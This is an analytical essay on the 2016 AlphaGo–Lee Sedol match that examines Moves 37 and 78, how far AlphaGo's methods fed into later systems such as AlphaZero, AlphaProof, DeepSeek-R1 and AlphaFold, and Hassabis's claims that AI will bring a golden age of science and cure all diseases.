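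Hassabis recalled in his March essay that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Redmond later called it creative and unique. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan, described it as rare and intriguing. He also admired Lee's answer, which Lee took an unusually long time to find.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The number presumably comes from the policy network, which DeepMind had built to predict human moves. The network had learned from strong players on an internet server, most of them amateurs, so if the number does come from it, the estimate applies to players like them rather than to people in general or professionals of Lee's standard. It is also unlikely to be precise, because the network had few examples of such rare moves to learn from. But it shows that AlphaGo was not copying a common human habit.

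In the invented example, the search first tried a move with this probability after about 50,000 visits. The real figure would differ, partly because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them in the formula. Still, Move 37 must have had far fewer visits than more ordinary moves at first, and it can only have become the most visited move by scoring better than they did.

Hassabis wrote in March that the move "proved to be decisive", because about 100 moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The Korea Times says the move is widely considered pivotal. In his commentary at the time, however, An Younggil described control of the game changing hands several times before the endgame.

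Later analysis gives good evidence that Move 37 was strong. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, would have made one exchange elsewhere and then played on the same point. But this doesn't show that AlphaGo would have lost without the move. That would require comparing it with AlphaGo's next best option, and since AlphaGo beat Lee in three other games, it may well have had another way to win this one.

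### Move 78

Lee played White again in the fourth game, and the first 11 moves were the same as in the second. He then took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build up a large, loose area at the top and in the centre, and invaded it late. Redmond compared this to the style of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). Lee had tried this strategy without success since the second game, and by move 77 it seemed to be failing again.

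Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed in the one-point gap between two enemy stones. It threatened to cut AlphaGo's central stones apart, which would have broken the wall around its potential territory and given Lee's stones inside a way to survive. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan who had been one of Lee's great rivals, called it a "divine move". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37.

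AlphaGo's reply was the mistake, but its estimate of its winning chances did not fall straight away. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79 and only came to that "realisation" around move 87. He added that he meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79, as WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported. AlphaGo therefore played four of its own turns on a false estimate. When the estimate fell, its play got worse, with a run of poor moves from 87 to 101. Programs of this kind often play badly when they are losing, because if every sensible line leads to defeat, the search may prefer a move that wins only when the opponent overlooks something obvious. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's 180th move.

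#### What DeepMind said about the cause

"We're not sure what happened yet," Hassabis said after the game, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. DeepMind's researchers went over the position with Redmond that night and again at breakfast.

By late June, DeepMind had two possible explanations for AlphaGo's failure to answer Move 78 correctly. According to notes on a talk by Aja Huang, one of his slides posed both as questions. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach (a horizon effect), or the value network may have had a weakness, perhaps because it had seen too few similar positions in training. Huang said that the latest version now answered Move 78 correctly. The note-taker had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more.

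That kind of fix doesn't show which explanation was right, because more training would improve both the value network and the policy network, and a better policy network would lead the search to the right answer sooner. DeepMind's documented position is therefore that the error had two plausible causes and that the program no longer made it.

#### What follows from the formula

A popular explanation for AlphaGo's loss is that it had dismissed move 78, Lee's wedge, as too unlikely. The search formula gives this some support. When AlphaGo was choosing move 77, the wedge was an improbable reply one step further down the tree, so the search had probably spent little time on it. AlphaGo reuses its earlier analysis, so it would have had little to draw on once Lee played the move.

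But this explains only part of what happened, because the wedge's low probability no longer mattered once Lee had played it and AlphaGo had to answer at move 79. AlphaGo spent about a minute on that answer, roughly its usual time, according to a user's chart in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. The same user argued that more time would probably not have helped, because the value network's estimate stayed high for another eight moves. If one more minute of search had been enough to expose the problem, AlphaGo should have found it at move 81 or 83. This fits both of Huang's explanations better than it fits the idea that AlphaGo failed only because it had given the wedge a low probability. Neither the formula nor the timing proves this, and only DeepMind's records of the search could.

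#### Was the move sound?

Move 78 probably did not work against the best reply. Garlock reported that Redmond had concluded by the next day that it "didn't actually work". The refutation Go players usually give is for Black to play at L10, directly below Lee's stone, threatening to capture it. AlphaGo played one point to the left, at K10. According to a user in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move"* (2018), the Korean 9-dan Kim Myungwan found that Move 78 fails after L10. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also found that KataGo would have stayed comfortably ahead as Black.

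But the refutation was hard to see. An Younggil said he missed L10 while watching the game. In 2018 a Go player analyzed the position with Leela Zero, a free program based on DeepMind's later methods. A user in the discussion that year noted that its first moves after the wedge were much the same as AlphaGo's. *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero for analysis* says that some professionals had suggested in their live commentary that the wedge would have worked if Lee had first played a preparatory move further to the left.

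The move was still a reasonable choice. Lee was losing against correct play, so by definition he had no sound winning move. The best he could do was make the position so difficult that his opponent went wrong. His move misled AlphaGo, at least one of the professionals watching, and, two years later, another program.

### Was Move 37 creative?

In April, Hassabis cited Move 37 as evidence that AI can be creative. Fan Hui makes a fuller case in remarks published by Google Arts & Culture. He says that no experienced human would have played the move and calls it "a moment of inspiration" from a program free of the tradition and teaching that shape human players. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had believed AlphaGo was "based on probability calculation" and that Move 37 changed his mind.

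Fan's description is too generous in one respect. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, and its policy network, which proposed moves, was trained to imitate human players. (Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.) But this arguably strengthens the case for creativity. The policy network gave Move 37 a low probability, which counted heavily against it, but the rest of the program outweighed that. The move's quality also matters to the case, since a merely random move would have been improbable too.

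On a sceptical reading, AlphaGo did nothing special at move 37. It ran the same search as at move 35 and, as always, played the most visited move. The "1 in 10,000" figure describes human play. People had stopped considering such moves, and a program that checks enough options will sometimes find a strong one that people neglect. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* argued similarly that extensive search made AlphaGo more likely to find the move, and added that nobody could say whether this made it less creative without first defining "creative".

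The sceptics are right about how AlphaGo found the move, but that does not settle whether the move was creative, because human creativity must also work by some process. Lee presumably found Move 78 by reading ahead through possible replies, and nobody thinks less of the move for that.

If "creative" just means original and valuable, Move 37 qualifies, though An Younggil called such a shoulder hit rare, not unheard of. The two readings don't really conflict under this definition, because search is how the program came to be creative. But many people would say that a creative player has an idea, meaning a general insight that also applies elsewhere, and that someone who stumbles on a good move by checking thousands of them does not have one.

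A record of AlphaGo's search could help show whether Move 37 meets that stricter definition. Silver and colleagues published a breakdown of one of AlphaGo's moves against Fan Hui, giving the policy network's probability, the value network's estimate, the fast playout results and the share of visits for each option. The same breakdown for Move 37, recorded as the search went on, would show where the move came from. If the value network rated the resulting position highly on its first evaluation, then AlphaGo had learned from self-play that this kind of central strength is worth more than people thought. That general lesson would be the closest thing to an idea that such a program could have. If the rating rose only after a long search, the move was mostly a calculation about one position.

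Another test is whether AlphaGo played fifth-line shoulder hits in other games when they were good and avoided them when they were bad. If it did, it had learned something about when the move works, even if it could not explain it. KataGo's agreement about Move 37 doesn't help much here, because it concerns the same position and KataGo also uses search.

The match supports the fairly modest claim that AlphaGo found a strong move that human players had been trained to overlook. That is enough to make similar programs interesting to scientists, who also face more possibilities than they can check. But Go has fixed rules and a definite result at the end of every game, and most scientific problems have neither.

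## How much of today's AI comes from AlphaGo?

Some of today's AI comes from AlphaGo, though less than Hassabis suggests. A few later DeepMind programs use AlphaGo's algorithm. Language models such as Gemini share a general idea with AlphaGo but get most of their abilities from other work. AlphaFold, the first example Hassabis gave in Seoul, also came from DeepMind but works quite differently.

"For me, Seoul is where the modern era" of AI began, Hassabis said on 29 April, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). He had made a stronger claim in his March essay, writing that the match heralded what is "now recognized as the modern era". The essay also said that DeepMind had since applied AlphaGo's approach to many areas of science, and that AlphaGo's search and planning techniques would be critical for AGI.

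Whether he is right depends on what counts as coming from AlphaGo. A later system might use the same algorithm, or only the general idea, such as learning from results that a computer can check. Or it might share no method with AlphaGo, but exist because AlphaGo's success gave the same people the confidence to try something else.

### The same algorithm

The AlphaGo that beat Lee learned first from human games. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Its only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-programmed ladder check. One neural network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer played games out to the end with a crude move predictor.

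The biggest change was to use search during training. AlphaGo's policy network had played its training games without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, and the search usually settled on a better move than the network's first guess, so the network could learn from the search. For each position, training adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

**(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)**

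- **z** is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- **v** is the result the network predicted from that position.
- **π(a)** is the probability the search gave to move *a*, based on how often it visited the move.
- **p(a)** is the probability the network gave the move before the search began.

The first part falls as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second falls as its first guesses move closer to the search's results. (The full formula has a third term, which stops the network's numbers from growing too large.) A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better results to learn from.

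After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits used in Seoul. It won all 100, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent ran on 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

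DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. Human examples had given the earlier program a head start but probably held it back later. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the final tests (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*), it played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined roughly 60 million.

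Training took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go. These times were so short only because Google had so many chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first experiments used 5,000 chips just to generate games. The algorithm was general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so no single network could play chess, shogi and Go.

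#### AlphaProof

All three games have exact rules and a definite result. So does Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs line by line. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing Lean proofs, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. The description of AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) supports his claim.

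In AlphaProof, a "position" is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved. A "move" is a tactic, a short command that takes the proof one step further. The network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs.

DeepMind had to change the search in two ways. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited. AlphaProof therefore samples some tactics from its network, and samples more along the lines that matter most. A proof can also split into several parts that all need proving, in which case the search scores the whole by the part with the longest proof.

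Self-play did not carry over to mathematics, where somebody has to supply the problems. In Go, every game starts from an empty board and the two players produce new positions by playing. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a garbled statement. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on those.

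At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, it reached a silver-medal score, although it needed days of computing. Some of AlphaProof's team had also worked on the earlier systems. Hubert had worked on AlphaZero, and Aja Huang, a co-author of the AlphaProof paper, had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul.

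But AlphaProof also learned from human material, which AlphaGo Zero had not. Before learning from its own proofs, its network learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate around 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written. In that respect AlphaProof is closer to the AlphaGo of 2016 than to AlphaZero. It also depends on text prediction, which has a separate history.

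### The same idea

Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent, with AlphaGo because it explores possible programs much as AlphaGo explored possible moves. The similarity is real but limited. A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem and an evaluator, a program that runs each proposed solution and scores it. Gemini models receive some of the best programs found so far and suggest changes. The evaluator scores the results, and the better ones go into a database that supplies the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection. The programs improve from round to round, but unlike AlphaGo, these models do not learn from the scores and have no opponent.

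AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that neural networks perform constantly. Multiplying two 4 by 4 grids in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A 1969 method by the German mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A computer can apply the method repeatedly to larger grids by dividing them into blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the grid.

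Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". DeepMind had worked on the same problem earlier with AlphaTensor, a system from the AlphaZero family. For 4 by 4 grids, AlphaTensor had improved on the known methods only in binary arithmetic. DeepMind therefore got further on this problem with a method less like AlphaGo's, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because AlphaEvolve came later and used Gemini.

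#### Language models that learn from checked answers

Hassabis also says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't specify which. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with a large language model that had learned to predict text. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each. A simple program then checked the answers, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code on test cases. It also checked that the model had laid out its answer in the required format. Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to this score:

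**A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group**

Here *r* is the reward for one answer, and the group is all 16 answers to the same question. Suppose four of them are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right answer to a hard question therefore counts for more than a right answer to an easy one. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

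The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to go back and correct itself. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of such reasoning, though the text it first learned from probably contained many.

This procedure resembles AlphaGo's self-play stage, which also made winning moves more likely. But that idea is older than AlphaGo. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, wrote in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that DeepMind built AlphaGo from "fairly standard pieces". AlphaGo's success may well have encouraged others to use those pieces, but that is a weaker connection than if DeepMind had invented them.

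#### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek also tried the more distinctive part of AlphaGo. It divided answers into steps, trained a value model to judge unfinished answers, and ran a tree search over the possible continuations. It planned to train both the value model and the model that generated answers on the answers the search found, and then repeat the process, much as AlphaGo Zero had done.

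The first obstacle was that text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second was the value model, which guided every step, so its errors affected the whole search. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge a half-finished argument. Search could improve the answers of a model that was already trained, but DeepSeek could not get the cycle of self-improvement to work. It cautioned that its failure did not show that the approach was impossible.

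AlphaProof suggests why the failure happened. It writes proofs in Lean, which defines what a step is and rejects any step that breaks the rules. Ordinary written reasoning has no such definition or check, and DeepSeek reported trouble both defining steps and checking them when it tried to reward them individually. AlphaGo's search therefore seems to work with language models where a computer can check each step of the reasoning.

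DeepSeek's results also show that this training depends heavily on the starting model. Two smaller models given the same kind of training did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner, but a language model that began with random letters would almost never produce a right answer, so training would have almost nothing to reward.

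### The same team: AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, predicts where the atoms end up from the order of the amino acids. It also looks up related proteins, mostly from other organisms, whose differences give clues to the shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space.

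The network holds this information in two tables. One contains the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. The network uses each table to update the other over 48 blocks of processing, taking account of simple geometry, such as the rule that if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A final stage uses the tables to build a three-dimensional structure, starting with every amino acid at the same point. The network then refines its output by taking it back in as input.

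The training was supervised, meaning the network learned from examples with known answers. These came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

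The main text and methods of their paper describe no self-play, reinforcement learning or game-tree search. The word "search" mostly refers to looking up related sequences in databases. In the step closest to self-play, AlphaFold predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and DeepMind trained a new network on the more confident predictions together with the experimental structures. But nothing checked those predictions the way a game's result checks a Go program's judgment, and the network could reach high accuracy without this step.

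DeepMind did not extend the logic of self-play from board games to AlphaFold, though some accounts say it did, including 吳 (2026) in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, a Taiwanese news report. The main component of the first AlphaFold, from 2018, was a neural network that worked from statistics about related sequences, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Jumper and colleagues call its successor, AlphaFold 2, a completely different model.

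In October 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped for a closer connection, writing in *AlphaGo Zero* that "similar techniques" might apply to protein folding. For the method that worked, Jumper and colleagues instead point to progress in computer vision and to attention, a technique that had succeeded in language processing. This makes it hard to accept Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo signalled "we now had the techniques" for real scientific problems, at least for protein folding, his best example.

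The remaining link is through people and confidence. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, three of whom had also signed the 2016 AlphaGo paper: Hassabis, David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu. So the overlap was in the leadership. Hassabis writes that he knew the technology was ready for science the moment DeepMind won in Seoul. Nobody can check that, but it is believable, and the win probably made it easier to justify years of expensive research on proteins.

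Even so, AlphaGo explains at most why DeepMind took up protein structure prediction when it did. Other groups were already using neural networks for it. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, an essay on AlphaFold's Lasker Award, stresses the decades of laboratory work and statistical methods behind AlphaFold. Without the roughly 100,000 protein structures scientists had already determined, AlphaFold would have had very little to learn from.

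### Other starting points for modern AI

People who don't trace today's AI to the Seoul match most often trace it to 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. The win convinced many researchers and companies that large networks would work if they had enough examples and fast graphics processors. Before then, anyone founding a company to build AGI seemed odd, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a commentary by someone at a Chinese AI laboratory.

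AlphaGo itself built on that breakthrough. Its networks were of the same broad type as the Toronto network and treated the board much like a 19 by 19 image. Ilya Sutskever, one of the Toronto network's three creators, co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper. If the modern era began when deep neural networks started to beat other methods, it began more than three years before Lee's match.

Another candidate is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It relies on attention, which lets the network decide how much weight to give every other word in a passage when it interprets a given word. Transformers process a whole passage at once in training instead of word by word, which made much larger language models practical. Among the systems in this section, attention is as common as reinforcement learning and more common than tree search:

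| System | Learned first from | Reinforcement learning | Tree search | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaProof | Text, code and human proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training data | Not in its own loop | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | Yes | Tried without success | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | Known protein structures | No | No | Yes |

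The transformer became important largely because companies trained it to predict the next word across much of the internet, and the models learned facts, translation and programming in the process. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which grew out of this work, in November 2022. 虎嗅网 argues that DeepMind had backed reinforcement learning while Hassabis underrated language models, and that the language-model approach won. The commentary is second-hand and gossipy, but events fit its main point. Google's leading AI model is now a language model, and AlphaGo's successors in mathematics also depend on text prediction.

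AlphaGo made famous the idea that a program can improve on human examples by learning from results. That idea has arguably mattered more to language models since 2024 than it did when ChatGPT appeared. DeepSeek's model, for example, solved about one AIME problem in six after training on text prediction, and more than three in four after reinforcement learning.

Hassabis is therefore right that AlphaGo's methods live on, but wrong to place the start of the modern era in Seoul. The match was the most persuasive early demonstration of one main ingredient of today's AI, but the other, learning from enormous amounts of human text, came from elsewhere. It is still unclear whether AGI will also need AlphaGo's kind of search, because such search has so far succeeded most clearly in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check every move.

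## Is AI bringing a golden age of science, as Hassabis predicts?

AI has arguably already brought a golden age to mathematics. It has given biologists a very useful tool, but so far this has changed what they study more than how much they discover. The prediction looks weakest in medicine. Regulators do not yet seem to have approved any drug designed with AI, and judging by Hassabis's own figures for drug development, AI is very unlikely to solve all diseases within 10 to 20 years.

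In Seoul, Hassabis talked about disease, the environment and new sources of energy, and Son reported that he called AlphaFold "only a taste" of what AI would do for science and medicine. Nobody can measure a golden age directly, but if he is right, there should be more discoveries, faster cures and better tools for energy and climate.

### What AlphaFold has changed in biology

DeepMind has used AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and anyone can look them up for free. Hassabis wrote in March that more than 3 million researchers use the database. A month earlier, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he had said that they use AlphaFold "every day", which is much harder to believe.

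Published research gives a rough check on these numbers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, linked AlphaFold 2 to 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers, but their count includes papers that cite other papers that cite AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025) put the number of papers citing AlphaFold at just over 35,000, so most of the 218,000 articles that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate use elements of AlphaFold in their methods must be linked to it indirectly. AlphaFold has spread widely by any of these measures, but the largest ones include people who may never have opened the database.

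#### A billion years of doctoral work?

Hassabis likes to compare AlphaFold's output with the work of doctoral students. A student might spend about five years finding the structure of one protein, so 200 million proteins would take a billion years of student work.

Five years is towards the slow end for measuring a structure, which takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). More importantly, AlphaFold did not save a billion years of work, because scientists would never have measured most of the 200 million structures it predicted. They have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, and measuring 200 million at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion.

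Scientists also tended to start with the proteins they most wanted to understand, so the average new prediction is probably worth less than the average measured structure. Still, they had left many important proteins unmeasured. Hill and Stein found that before AlphaFold, only 8% of the about 570,000 proteins in SwissProt, a curated database that includes all the human ones, had a measured structure.

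AlphaFold also predicts a protein's structure rather than measuring it. In X-ray crystallography, for example, scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from how the rays scatter. AlphaFold instead calculates a likely shape and estimates how reliable each part of it is. The result is often about as accurate as an experiment, but it can be wrong about a particular protein, and it usually shows one shape where a real protein may move between several. A small error may not matter to someone who wants a general idea of what a protein does, but it can matter a great deal to a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket on its surface.

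#### Experiments have continued

Hill and Stein found that the rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment has barely changed since 2021, and leading journals still publish the results. If the predictions were good enough to replace measurements, that rate should have fallen. They add that continuing at this rate may not be efficient, since many of these scientists have permanent jobs and years of training in the experimental methods and may simply prefer to carry on.

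But many of them use AlphaFold in their experiments. Turning X-ray data into a structure is easier with an approximate model to start from. Scientists used to take that model from a similar protein that had already been measured, but some proteins had no such relative. By the end of Hill and Stein's study period, more than half of the new structures for those proteins started from a model derived from AlphaFold, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that published their paper.

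Ampudia Vicente and Richardson seem to reach a different conclusion. They found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. How can AlphaFold's users be measuring so many more structures when the total has hardly moved?

Part of the answer may be that AlphaFold's users produce too few of the new structures for their gains to stand out in the total. If they produce a fifth, a 47% boost to their output raises the total by only about 7%. Another part may be that the busiest laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces this problem but cannot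 remove it completely. The true effect on an individual researcher is therefore probably positive and smaller than 45%.

The Innovation Growth Lab, where the researchers work, acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported their study but says the lab kept full control of the methods. The results don't look promotional, since AlphaFold's users published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more, about the same as for other important recent advances in the field.

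#### A shift towards neglected proteins

The best evidence that AlphaFold has led to new knowledge comes from Hill and Stein, who compared proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021 with proteins that had none. AlphaFold's predictions added little to what scientists knew about the first group, but were a large and sudden gain for the second. After the predictions came out, the amount of basic research published on the second group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the first, with the larger effects towards the end of the period. The new papers were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that it caused the increase.

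The result is a relative one, so scientists may have done more research in total, or they may have done the same amount but moved from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones. Hill and Stein describe it as a change in the direction of research. Such a change is still valuable, because scientists had neglected many of the unfamiliar proteins mainly for lack of information.

The next step would be to turn these proteins into drug targets, and there is no sign of that yet. Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether a chemical sticks to a given protein, one of the first things a drug developer needs to know. In three years, these experiments had not shifted towards the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy, and some of this work may be unpublished because drug companies keep much of their testing secret. But the result makes sense if biologists need to find out what a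 protein does before anyone can sensibly design a drug against it.

### Can AI solve all diseases in 10 to 20 years?

Hassabis returned to this ambition in May at Google's I/O conference, in front of a screen that read "A new golden age of scientific discovery". *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* (Song, 2026), by The Verge's reporter on health gadgets, responded "Not so fast!" It called the claim bold and noted that Hassabis had delivered it "with a completely deadpan face".

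Hassabis does not seem to have answered Song. But he had already conceded the main difficulties in February, when he told Fortune that it takes ten years on average to get from understanding a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, to a drug ready to sell, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. He plans to do nearly all of the searching and designing on computers, which he says is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than laboratory work. He accepts that the results will still need human trials.

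Clinical trials make his timetable hard to meet. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients and helps find the right dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. AI can help design a molecule quickly, but testing how a year of treatment affects patients still takes at least a year.

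#### Nearly eleven years for one drug

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much time AI can currently save. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's timetable for the years ahead.

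| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About 18 months later | It selects a molecule to develop |
| 2025 | Phase 2a results published |
| July 2026 | Phase 3 launched |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins the trial |
| December 2029 | First phase 3 results |
| September 2030 | Approval, if everything goes well |

That is nearly eleven years. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that choosing a molecule normally takes two and a half to four years, so AI probably saved one to two and a half years. That is useful, but only about a tenth to a fifth of the total. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said of the later stages, "After that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Finding patients for phase 3 alone is expected to take more than two years.

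Hassabis's two deadlines are 2036 and 2046. A drug started today and developed on rentosertib's schedule would reach patients in 2037. If it failed in phase 3 and the developers started again, the replacement would arrive in about 2047, just after the later deadline. That leaves time for only one full round of attempts at each disease, so developers would have to run many at once and hope that at least one worked.

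The number of candidates they would need depends on each one's chance of succeeding, *p*. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance for each candidate | Candidates needed for a 90% chance of a drug | Candidates needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 30% | 7 | 20 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 |

The last column matters because Hassabis said "all". Suppose there were only 1,000 diseases, far fewer than there really are. Even with a 99.9% chance of success for each one, developers would still miss one on average. Reaching that chance at today's 10% success rate would take 66,000 drug programmes, nearly all of which would have to start within the next few years. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs, had 17 programmes in February, enough to produce about two drugs at that rate, and hoped eventually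 to have hundreds.

The table is also too optimistic, because candidates for the same disease do not fail independently. If scientists have misunderstood the disease, every drug based on that misunderstanding will fail, however well AI designs it.

AI might raise the success rate, which would help a lot, but so far the evidence is mixed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last into later trials. This is roughly what one would expect, because a well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to break down too soon, which helps in phase 1, while later trials depend more on whether the target was the right one. Bilodeau gives the example of VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got past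 an early trial.

#### How good are the drugs so far?

In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Patients could also stay on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe, and rates of side effects were similar in all four groups.

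The more exciting result was the change in how much air patients could force out of their lungs in one breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. On average, it fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group and rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it, so a real improvement would be important.

But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. Insilico executives were also among the scientists who published the results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The phase 3 trial should settle the matter by comparing the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks.

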